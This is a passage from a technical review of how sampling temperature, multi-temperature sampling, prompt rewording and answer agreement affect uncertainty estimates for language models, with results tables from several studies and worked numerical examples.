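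A year later, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, published results that pointed towards a higher setting for at least one score. They graded each model's greedy answer throughout and changed the temperature only for the extra samples used to judge it. One score measured how closely an answer's meaning matched five other samples. The other was semantic entropy with probabilities adjusted for length. The AUROC figures for Llama 2 13B, also an old model now, were:

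| Dataset | Similarity, T = 0.5 | Similarity, T = 1 | Semantic entropy, T = 0.5 | Semantic entropy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| CoQA | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| Natural Questions | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.745 |

The similarity score improved on all three datasets, while semantic entropy barely changed on two of them, probably because this version of semantic entropy also uses token probabilities. When all the samples for a question match, a score based only on comparing them is the same whatever the question, but the token probabilities still vary. A temperature that is too low is therefore a bigger problem for someone who can only send and receive text, because they have to rely on comparing samples.

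Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve open models that answer questions about images, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. Each model answered at T = 0.1, and the researchers then tried to predict which answers were wrong. One predictor was the highest uncertainty at any token in the answer. On short answers, it had an AUROC of 0.62 with uncertainties from the original run and 0.75 with those from a second run at T = 1. The gain was only 0.04 on sentence-length answers and 0.01 on long ones. The second run was necessary because a different token at any step changes all the later probabilities, so rescaling the first run's stored scores would not give the same result.

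This predictor measures uncertainty about tokens within a single run, not disagreement between runs. Seifi and colleagues also drew ten samples at T = 1 and grouped them by meaning. Multiple-choice answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form answers. Even T = 1 can therefore be too low to reveal much doubt when the answer is a single letter. Seifi and colleagues compared only two temperatures, which is enough to show that 0.1 is a poor choice for measuring uncertainty but not to find the best temperature.

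The choice of temperature may matter less within the ordinary range. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After every step of a solution, the model finished it five times, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers. Solutions in which this entropy never rose by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next were right more often than the rest, by 23.1 percentage points when the completions used T = 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0.

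Zhao expects low temperatures to understate uncertainty and high ones to add noise, but these four figures show no clear trend. The 95% confidence interval for the gap at T = 0.7 runs from 9.5 to 34.3 points and contains all four, so 300 problems are too few to establish that any setting is better. The signal seems to persist under a moderate change in temperature.

### Choosing the temperature automatically

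With a few hundred questions whose answers are known, the simplest approach is to try several temperatures and keep the one with the best AUROC. Du and colleagues offer a method for people who have no such answers. They call it TURN, short for Turning Point Temperature Selection, and it looks for the temperature at which the quality of the text begins to collapse. It has five steps:

1. List candidate temperatures from 0 upwards in steps of 0.1.
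2. Pick a question at random, generate one output at each temperature, and compute the model's average entropy over the next token in each output.
3. Repeat with other questions and average the results, which gives one entropy figure H(T) for each temperature.
4. Take the logarithm of H(T) and find the first temperature at which the curve stops bending downwards and starts bending upwards.
5. Use that temperature for majority voting. Add 0.1 if some other check will pick the best single output, since that only needs one good run.

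The fourth step in effect tracks the percentage growth in entropy. Suppose that H is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.42 at temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Its growth slows from 25% to 20% to 13% by T = 0.8, then rises to 24%, so TURN picks 0.8. Up to that point, a higher temperature mostly spreads the model's choices among sensible tokens, but beyond it unsuitable tokens begin to dominate.

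Du and colleagues tested TURN with 13 open models on 200 competition maths problems, taking a majority vote over 128 runs. They counted a temperature as near-optimal if its accuracy was within two percentage points of the best they found by trial. TURN's choice was near-optimal for 12 of the 13 models. On average, its accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the best temperature, compared with 0.8 points below when every model used T = 0.7, 8.6 for T = 0.1 and 7.2 for T = 1.1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding extreme settings, and TURN adds about half a point over a sensible default. It takes little compute, because about 40 outputs per temperature were enough in a check on one model.

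The best temperature also depended on the number of runs. Small batches did better at lower temperatures, where each run is more likely to be right, while larger batches could benefit from the extra variety at higher temperatures. Beyond about 32 runs, the best temperature range hardly changed.

TURN's main limitation as a way to get a reliability score is that it is designed to make the vote accurate. A temperature can produce the right winner on most questions and still give nearly the same agreement on right and wrong answers. Du and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, so their results don't show which temperature gives the best warning of an error. TURN also requires token probabilities and control over the temperature, which rules out many commercial models. Another method, Monte Carlo Temperature, avoids choosing a single value by drawing the runs at several temperatures.

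### How post-training changes the response to temperature

Post-training changes how much a given temperature spreads a model's answers. A base model has learned only to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, give responses that people prefer, or solve problems with checkable answers.

In theory, T = 1 is a reasonable starting point for a base model, because pretraining fits the model's probabilities at that temperature to its training text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this from tokens to meanings. According to its theory, the share of a base model's answers with a given meaning should match how often that meaning is right, provided the questions resemble the training data and the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. Step-by-step reasoning can break the second condition,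 because the model may not be able to predict an answer it has yet to work out. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, although it doesn't rule it out.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model's answer probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on several tests, which suggested that the miscalibration might be easy to repair. One would expect this result if the training had roughly multiplied every raw score by 2.5, because a temperature of 2.5 divides every score by the same number.

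However, a single temperature multiplier can't describe the effect of RLHF on every kind of prompt. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers gave successive versions of a chat model ten creative and ten factual prompts and sampled 25 responses to each. With more RLHF, raising the temperature still produced varied poems, but the responses to factual prompts became increasingly alike, as if the training had lowered the temperature for those prompts and not for the creative ones.

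Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing on later models using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A value of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five, and near the start of a response it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. With so few likely tokens to choose from, changing the temperature has less effect.

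They also measured accuracy on the science and maths part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The first two columns of figures are accuracies in percent without top-p truncation. The last two give the fall in percentage points between T = 0.6 and T = 1, without truncation and with top-p set to 0.9:

| Model | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | Fall, no truncation | Fall, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 74.0 | 63.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
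| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77.6 | 75.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 53.5 | 37.0 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.5 | 50.5 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The large instruction-tuned model's accuracy hardly changed with temperature, while its base version lost a seventh of its accuracy. The last model, which learned from the output of a reasoning model and writes long solutions before answering, lost less than the other two of its size. Yang and colleagues report that the effect on post-trained models is typically below 10%, but the small instruction-tuned Llama lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy when they raised the temperature and removed truncation together, so size evidently matters too. Truncation reduced the loss for every model, as expected if much of the harm comes from very unlikely tokens.

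Post-training can raise the best temperature for voting. Du and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B on maths problems. The base model did best at the lowest temperatures, the instruction-tuned version at somewhat higher ones, and a version trained specifically on maths at the highest. Across their models, those that were more certain about their tokens at T = 0.5 tended to have higher best ranges, with a correlation of −0.895 between entropy and the middle of the range. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task. A model that has concentrated its probability on sensible steps can be sampled at a higher temperature before unsuitable tokens appear, and it needs a higher temperature to produce any variety. Their maths tests sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which will have made high temperatures look safer than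 they are without that limit.

The same temperature can therefore produce quite different amounts of randomness in two models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On a set of competition questions at T = 0.6, the base model had an output entropy of 0.47 and the trained version had 0.22. The trained version needed T = 0.9 to reach 0.47. If it shows higher agreement at T = 0.6, some of the difference may come from its sharper probabilities rather than better knowledge. Matching the entropy first makes the comparison fairer. Users of commercial models with a fixed temperature can't do that, so they need to test one model's agreement cut-off on questions with known answers before applying it to another model.

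## Drawing the runs at several temperatures

Multi-temperature sampling draws the runs for one question at two or more temperatures, which avoids the search for a single best temperature. Some researchers use it to get a better reliability score, and others use it to find correct answers that a model gives only at certain temperatures.

### Checking a low-temperature answer against varied samples

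The oldest design gives two temperatures separate jobs. A low temperature produces the answer the user will see. A high temperature produces samples that serve only to test that answer. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, has four steps:

1. Generate the response at T = 0.
2. Ask the same question 20 more times at T = 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the response with each sample, for instance by asking a language model whether the sample supports it.
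4. Average the results for each sentence. If few samples support a sentence, the model may have made it up.

Farquhar and colleagues used a similar arrangement for semantic entropy in 2024. They graded one answer drawn at T = 0.1 and computed the entropy from ten others drawn at T = 1. The models in both studies are now outdated, but researchers still use the arrangement, as Seifi and colleagues did in 2026 for questions about images.

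SelfCheckGPT measures how well the samples support one particular response. Semantic entropy measures how much the samples disagree with each other, without using the low-temperature answer. The two measures usually agree, but they can give different results. Suppose that at T = 1 one first token has probability 0.10 and leads to answer A, while fifteen others have probability 0.06 each and all lead to B. At T = 0.1, the user sees A about 92% of the time. At T = 1, 90% of the samples answer B. Their entropy is only 0.33 nats, which makes the question look fairly safe, although only one sample in ten supports A. Counting the samples that match the displayed answer would reveal this without drawing more samples.

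### Giving each run its own temperature

Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, set out to remove the need for tuning. They had found that the best temperature for semantic entropy moved around a good deal. For the open model Falcon-40B it was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct it was 1.0 on TriviaQA. Their method works like this:

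1. Choose a lowest and a highest temperature, here 0.1 and 1.0.
2. Space as many temperatures as there are runs evenly between them. Five runs give 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0.
3. Sample one answer at each temperature.
4. Compute the usual score, such as semantic entropy, as if all the answers came from a single temperature.

The tested version of the method uses the same five temperatures for every question, because it draws five values without replacement from a list of five. The general version draws temperatures at random from a distribution, as the method's name suggests.

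They tested it on Falcon-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all now old. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SVAMP and the biology set BioASQ, with 1,000 from each except SVAMP, which is smaller. For every question they drew one more answer at T = 0.1 and had Claude Haiku 3.5 grade it. They were therefore testing how well the score predicted whether a low-temperature answer was right, as in the two-temperature design.

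The benchmark was the best fixed temperature for each combination of model and dataset, chosen using the test results. The ladder's AUROC was on average 3.77% below this benchmark. AUROC was 5.34% below it with the fixed temperature that did best on average across the other models and datasets, and 5.85% below it with a fixed temperature picked at random. These percentages are relative, so a drop from 0.800 to 0.770 counts as 3.75%. The ladder beat the best-on-average temperature in 63% of the comparisons and the random one in 72%.

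The overall averages combine five scores that responded quite differently. Averaging the published results for each score gives these shortfalls in percent:

| Score | Ladder | Best average temperature | Random temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Number of groups | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
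| P(True) | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

P(True) asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True". This score performed worse with the ladder than with a random temperature, but the ladder was the best of the three options for the four scores that measure spread.

Much of the ladder's lead over the average temperature comes from one model. Excluding P(True), the ladder fell 2.0% short on Falcon-40B, while the average temperature fell 8.0% short. On the other three models, they fell 2.8% and 3.3% short, respectively. Falcon-40B is the only one of the four models without instruction tuning, and its average temperature was based on results from the three tuned models. Base and tuned models respond differently to temperature, so a poor match is unsurprising. The ladder seems mainly to protect against applying a temperature chosen on other models to one it doesn't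 suit.

Cecere and colleagues also report that the ladder was statistically on a par with the best fixed temperature for every score, model and dataset. That is hard to accept for P(True) with Falcon-7B-Instruct on BioASQ, where the ladder lowered AUROC from 0.617 to 0.442. Even for semantic entropy, it lowered Mistral's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.824 to 0.754, and failing to detect a difference of that size does not show that there is none. However, the comparison favors fixed temperatures, because nobody could choose the best one in advance and the highest of several noisy results is partly high by luck. The ladder still beat it in 13 of 68 comparisons.

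The ladder is a sensible default for measuring agreement or entropy when someone has an open model, can draw only five runs and has no labelled questions. The tests covered sentence-length answers, so they don't show how well it works with models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

### Hard problems that only some temperatures solve

Wu and colleagues used several temperatures for a different purpose, to find out how many problems a model can solve if it gets a great many attempts. They ran four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They generated one run per question at T = 0 and 1,024 at each of the other twelve temperatures, or 12,289 runs per question. They counted a question as solved if at least one run was right (pass@k, with k equal to the number of runs).

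The questions came from five sources: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school maths competition with 30 problems a year in these tests; the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500; 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench; and 200 questions from Hi-ToM, which asks what characters in a story believe about where an object is. The comparison was with 1,024 runs at T = 0.6. The table gives the percentage of questions solved:

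| Model | AIME 2025, T = 0.6 | AIME 2025, all | Hi-ToM, T = 0.6 | Hi-ToM, all | Five-test average, T = 0.6 | Five-test average, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 71.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 | 73.3 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 68.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 55.0 | 49.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 | 36.7 | 71.5 | 82.5 | 45.7 | 54.9 |

Across all models and tests, the extra temperatures added 7.3 percentage points on average. But they also multiplied the number of runs by twelve, and more runs can solve more problems at any temperature. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B 13,312 times on each AIME 2025 problem at T = 0.7 alone. The model solved no more problems than it had with 1,024 runs. Spreading a similar number of runs over the temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 percentage points.

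This control is by far the best evidence that temperature itself matters, but it covers only one model and one set of 30 problems. It also doesn't entirely rule out luck. If the model solved each of those two problems only once in all its runs at the other temperatures, it could easily have failed on both at a temperature where its chance of success was the same.

The same caution applies to their worked example, which asks how many zeros sin(7π sin(5x)) has between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, two of 1,024 runs solved it properly, by noting that sin(5x) must be a multiple of 1/7 and counting the solutions for each multiple. At T = 0.9, no run did, and typical attempts guessed from a list of approximate crossing points. This difference could be due to chance, because if the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 runs would still contain no success about one time in seven.

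Lucky guesses were another concern. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 runs. When 32 or fewer of the 1,024 runs on an AIME problem were right, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human solutions, and they threw out runs that had reached the answer by invalid steps. In the control, the extra runs at T = 0.7 at first appeared to solve new problems, but this check rejected those runs. The other tests had no GPT-5 check, though LiveCodeBench programs had to pass hidden test cases and Hi-ToM runs had to get every intermediate belief right.

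The average accuracy of a single run was nearly the same at every temperature, because easy problems dominate that average and the models solved those at any setting. Temperature mattered only on problems with very low success rates. Wu and colleagues couldn't find one temperature that was best for all of these, because the best setting seemed to vary by problem. For one AIME problem, success became practically certain after 128 runs at T = 1.1 and 256 runs at T = 0.7.

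Polaris-4B-Preview is a version of Qwen3-4B trained further by reinforcement learning. With runs spread over temperatures up to 1.4, the original Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, as many as Polaris solved at T = 1.4. Two of the three problems each model failed were the same. The original model never matched Polaris when all its runs used a single temperature.

All of these gains depend on a checker that can identify correct answers. A user without one would have some 12,000 runs, perhaps two of them correct, and neither a majority vote nor low token entropy can reliably pick out correct runs that rare. Entropy is more useful on easier problems, but even there, correct runs had lower entropy than wrong ones at high temperatures and higher entropy at low temperatures. Sampling at many temperatures is therefore worth the extra computation mainly when answers are easy to check,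 as with a program that has a good set of tests.

### Voting within and across temperatures

Most of those 12,289 runs go to waste on questions that the model gets right almost every time. Wu and colleagues designed a voting rule to detect such questions and stop early. They first dropped temperatures 0.1 to 0.3, having found that higher temperatures could also produce the correct runs that appeared there. The rule then proceeds in rounds:

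1. Sample one run at each remaining temperature and add its answer to that temperature's own pool.
2. Within each pool, find the most common answer. If its share is below 0.8 at any temperature, go back to step 1.
3. If every temperature passes, take its most common answer as one vote and compare the votes.
4. If all the votes match (a threshold of 1.0), mark the question as easy and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

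Suppose that after ten rounds eight of the temperatures have given the answer 70 in all ten runs, while T = 1.2 has given it in seven. Sampling continues because its share of 0.7 is below the threshold. If T = 1.2 then gives 70 in each of the next five rounds, its share reaches 12 out of 15, or 0.8, and sampling stops for this question. A rule based on shares also needs a minimum number of rounds, because after the first round every pool holds a single answer and every temperature passes step 2 automatically.

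On the AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench problems, the models solved as many questions with the rule as with full sampling and used 25% to 54% less computation. Dropping three of the twelve temperatures accounts for 25 percentage points of that saving. The saving was exactly 25.0% for the smallest model on both AIME sets, so early stopping contributed nothing there. The largest saving was for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where early stopping cut about two fifths of the remaining runs.

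The results on Hi-ToM were different. With Qwen3-1.7B the rule saved 78% of the computation, but the share of questions solved fell from 55.0% to 42.0%, a loss of 26 questions out of 200. With Qwen3-4B the share fell from 92.0% to 86.5%. Most of these losses were probably questions on which all nine temperatures settled on the same wrong answer, so sampling stopped before a correct run appeared. Wu and colleagues intended the rule only for deciding when to stop sampling, and they point out that a model's most common answer may be wrong.

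### What pooling hides

Putting all the answers into one pool discards the information about which temperature produced which answer. A standard identity, the law of total variance, shows how much of the variation lies within temperatures and how much between them. Give each run a 1 if it ends in answer A and a 0 otherwise. If p_t is A's share at temperature t and p̄ is the average of those shares, then with equal numbers of runs at each temperature

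$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between}}$$

where m is the number of temperatures. In the earlier example with one strong path and three weak ones, A's share was 0.57 at T = 0.5, 0.40 at T = 1 and 0.32 at T = 2. The average is 0.43 and the total variance is 0.245. Of this, 0.234 lies within temperatures and 0.011 between them.

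Temperature explains less than 5% of the variation, even though the most common answer changes from A to B as the temperature rises. A vote pooled across temperatures would return B with a share of 0.57, which wouldn't show that A was the most common answer at the lowest temperature.

Two questions can also have identical pooled scores for different reasons. In this invented example, the leading answer has an average share of 0.70 on both:

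| Question | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | Pooled | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only at high temperature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.058 | 0.152 |
| Scatters at every temperature | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.206 | 0.004 |

The model's answers to the scattering question vary at every temperature, which is a reason to doubt them. The results for the other question are harder to interpret. If the runs at T = 1.5 give many unrelated answers, they probably went wrong after sampling unsuitable tokens, and the low-temperature answer may still be sound. If they mostly give the same new answer, several less probable lines of reasoning may lead to it, and the low-temperature answer is worth checking again.

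The ladder of five temperatures can't make this distinction, because measuring the variation within a temperature takes at least two runs at that temperature. It also gives every answer the same weight in the pooled entropy, although a dissenting answer at T = 0.1 is a far stronger warning than the same answer at T = 1. Suppose a question comes down to two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the less likely token would appear about twice in 10,000 runs, so if a dissenting answer turns up there, the two options must be much closer than 0.7 and 0.3. The two-stage vote keeps the temperatures separate, but it would continue sampling on both questions in the table.

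Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea, using token entropy across temperatures to sort questions by difficulty. Low entropy that hardly changed with temperature suggested an easy question, and very high entropy suggested one that the model couldn't solve. They abandoned the signal because typical entropy values differed too much between datasets for one cut-off to work on all of them. They were trying to save computation and measured uncertainty about tokens, so their test doesn't show whether the split in final answers would help predict errors.

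Such a test would need many runs. With ten runs at each of the three temperatures in the path-counting example, chance alone would add about 0.016 to the measured between-temperature variance, more than the true value of 0.011. With a hundred runs at each, it would add less than 0.002. Far fewer runs would be enough to detect large differences like the one in the table.

### Rewording the prompt

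Another way to get varied answers is to reword the question and keep the temperature fixed. A user writes several versions with the same meaning, collects an answer to each, and groups and counts the answers as before. With greedy decoding, all the variation comes from the wording.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, compared altering the input with temperature sampling on SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small model that answers questions about images. They made eight versions of each input by altering both the text and the image without changing the meaning, and decoded each greedily. They also drew eight samples from the original input at a temperature above zero. On nine benchmarks with 1,000 examples each, a majority vote scored 40.9 on average with altered inputs and 36.4 with temperature sampling.

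Voting over altered inputs and voting over temperature samples both averaged below the 43.8 that the model scored with a single ordinary answer. This is mainly because of one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, where the score fell from 68.5 to less than 4 with either method. Without that benchmark, the averages are 45.5 for altered inputs, 40.6 for temperature sampling and 40.7 for a single answer.

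About four fifths of the remaining advantage comes from three benchmarks on which the model originally scored below 10, including two on which it scored zero. A score of zero on ordinary questions about pictures suggests that the answers were in the wrong format, which a change of wording may have fixed. The two methods differed by at most 0.4 points on three benchmarks about reading charts and text, where the model originally scored above 70.

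Kaya and colleagues got their best average, 47.9, by building a single shared answer token by token rather than taking a vote. At each step, their method averages the next-token probabilities over the eight versions and adds the most probable token. Arzhantsev and colleagues' answer sharpening multiplies the probabilities instead. Averaging makes it easier for a token to be chosen when a few versions give it a high probability and the rest give it a low one.

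These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether disagreement between rewordings predicts errors better than disagreement between samples. Repeated sampling shows how consistently the model answers one exact prompt, while rewording shows whether the answer depends on details of phrasing that shouldn't matter. But a careless paraphrase can change the question and make a sound answer look unstable.

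A user can measure the variation within and between wordings by sampling several runs for each wording and applying the variance split with wordings in place of temperatures. If three wordings give the leading answer shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the total variance is 0.21, with 0.13 within wordings and 0.08 between them. The third wording would be worth rereading in case its meaning is slightly different.

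### Which current models accept a temperature

Rewording also has the advantage of working on the many commercial models with a fixed temperature. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic's Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same restriction.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same settings can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October. A November entry about watermarks refers to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that older model evidently still accepts one. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature users may set for that model on Amazon's cloud service.

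OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when the user sets the reasoning effort to "none". According to LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests on to many providers, GPT-6 Astra also takes no temperature while reasoning is on. OpenAI's document *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from low to max, without "none", so if LiteLLM is right, users can't set a temperature on that model at all.

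A user who gets an error at least knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, ignores the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7, so someone who ran the five-step ladder through it would get five runs at a single temperature and no warning. A quick check is to ask the model for a random word 20 times at T = 0 and 20 times at T = 1. If the answers are equally varied at both, the setting probably has no effect.

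Besides repeating or rewording a question, users of these models can change the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for how deeply it does so, with medium as the default. OpenAI lets developers change the effort on GPT-6 Astra mid-conversation.

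Varying reasoning effort is a poor substitute for varying temperature in a reliability score, because less reasoning can produce more errors on hard questions. If runs at low and high effort disagree, the question may need the extra reasoning. In that case, the high-effort answer is more likely to be right, and the disagreement is no reason to distrust it. Comparing several runs at each effort level makes more sense than pooling one run from each.

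The ladder and the two-stage vote remain practical on models with downloadable weights, because users who run them on their own hardware control the sampling.

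## How well agreement predicts a correct answer

In most tests, answers with higher agreement are right more often, but how much more often depends heavily on the model and the questions. Agreement separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on some maths problems, but does little better than guessing on some multiple-choice questions.

### A large audit on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 runs that 53 people submitted for a graduate computer science course. The runs used the nano, mini and full sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Each person sampled 50 runs per question at T = 1 and compared either two sizes or mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

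Ding measured how well agreement tracked whether the most common answer was right, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. Scoring answers only as right or wrong limits how high the correlation can go, so these values understate the relationship. Ignoring ties, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 and 0.59 to about 0.87.

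The results on GPQA were:

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Rank correlation | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| Mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| Mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| Full GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The full model's answers agreed with each other most, but it was no more accurate than mini. Its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when agreement was at least 0.8, so keeping only the high-agreement answers barely helped. When mini reasoned step by step, the same filter cut the error rate from 42% to 28%. Agreement and correctness were more strongly correlated on AIME, where wrong answers can vary more. The correlations there were 0.47 for nano, 0.52 to 0.59 for mini and 0.31 for the full model.

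The main weakness of the data is that participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and the full model on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 runs each and recorded versions. The full model again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right on 48% of the questions. The correlations were much closer, at 0.35 for the full model and 0.41 for mini, and the sample was too small to tell them apart. The repeat supports the finding that the full model repeats itself more without being right more often, but gives little support to the finding that its agreement is a worse predictor.

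Repeating the same prompt can't show whether a multiple-choice answer depends on the order of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each letter as the correct answer, and sampled 50 answers per question in the original order and in each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with the full model. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was in that position. A model can therefore show high agreement on an answer that changes when the options are reordered. Shuffling the options between runs would reveal this as disagreement.

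Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling. A preference for certain letters doesn't explain this, because such a preference should help about as often as it hurts when each letter is correct equally often. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

A smaller check, in which three Claude models answered each of 48 GPQA questions ten times, showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, 0.94, but was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of about two questions. When agreement was at least 0.8, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

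An accuracy of 58% is also surprisingly low for Opus 4.7. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports 69.5% on the full GPQA Diamond set for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, though with reasoning switched on, whereas Ding's prompts asked for a direct answer. Ding also notes that a few of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of these confident errors may be faults in the test.

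In Ding's data, agreement was useful for deciding when to stop sampling, even where it was a poor guide to correctness. Stopping once the runs had reached a consensus cut the average number of runs from 50 to 19.8 with no increase in errors. Using agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model worked less well. The best such system answered 36% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 40% for mini alone, because it sent the hard questions to a model that was no better at them.

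### Agreement and stated confidence

A model can state its confidence in the same run as its answer, so agreement justifies the extra runs only if it predicts correct answers better than stated confidence does. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. They compared agreement across five samples with signals from a single run: stated confidence, the balance of hedging and checking phrases, those two combined, and response length. Agreement was the only one that worked well on both trivia and maths questions.

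Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They scored each answer by the share of three further samples that matched it, and found stated confidence far ahead. The AUROC figures on TriviaQA from both studies are:

| Signal | Apple's on-device model | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
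|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Agreement | 0.749 (five samples) | 0.765 (three samples) | 0.790 (three samples) |

Agreement predicted correct answers about equally well in the two studies, which conflict only over stated confidence. Apple's model gave an average confidence of about 99%, almost regardless of whether it was right. Both studies used TriviaQA, so the task can't explain the conflict.

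The model is a more likely reason, but small size alone doesn't make stated confidence useless. Pandey and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 on a mixture of trivia and exam questions. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.70 for the same model on TriviaQA alone. Differences in the questions and prompts may together explain the gap.

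Meyer and colleagues used only three extra samples per question, which limited how well agreement could predict a correct answer. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors matched all three and so had the highest possible agreement score. Even if every correct answer had also matched all three, the ties with those four errors would have limited the AUROC to (5 + 4 × 0.5)/9 = 0.78. More samples would break some of the ties. A wrong answer that the model gives in 80% of runs has a 51% chance of appearing in all of three samples but only an 11% chance of appearing in all of ten. More samples would not help with an error that the model makes every time, and Ding's results with 50 runs per question show that a large number of samples doesn't guarantee that agreement will predict correctness well.

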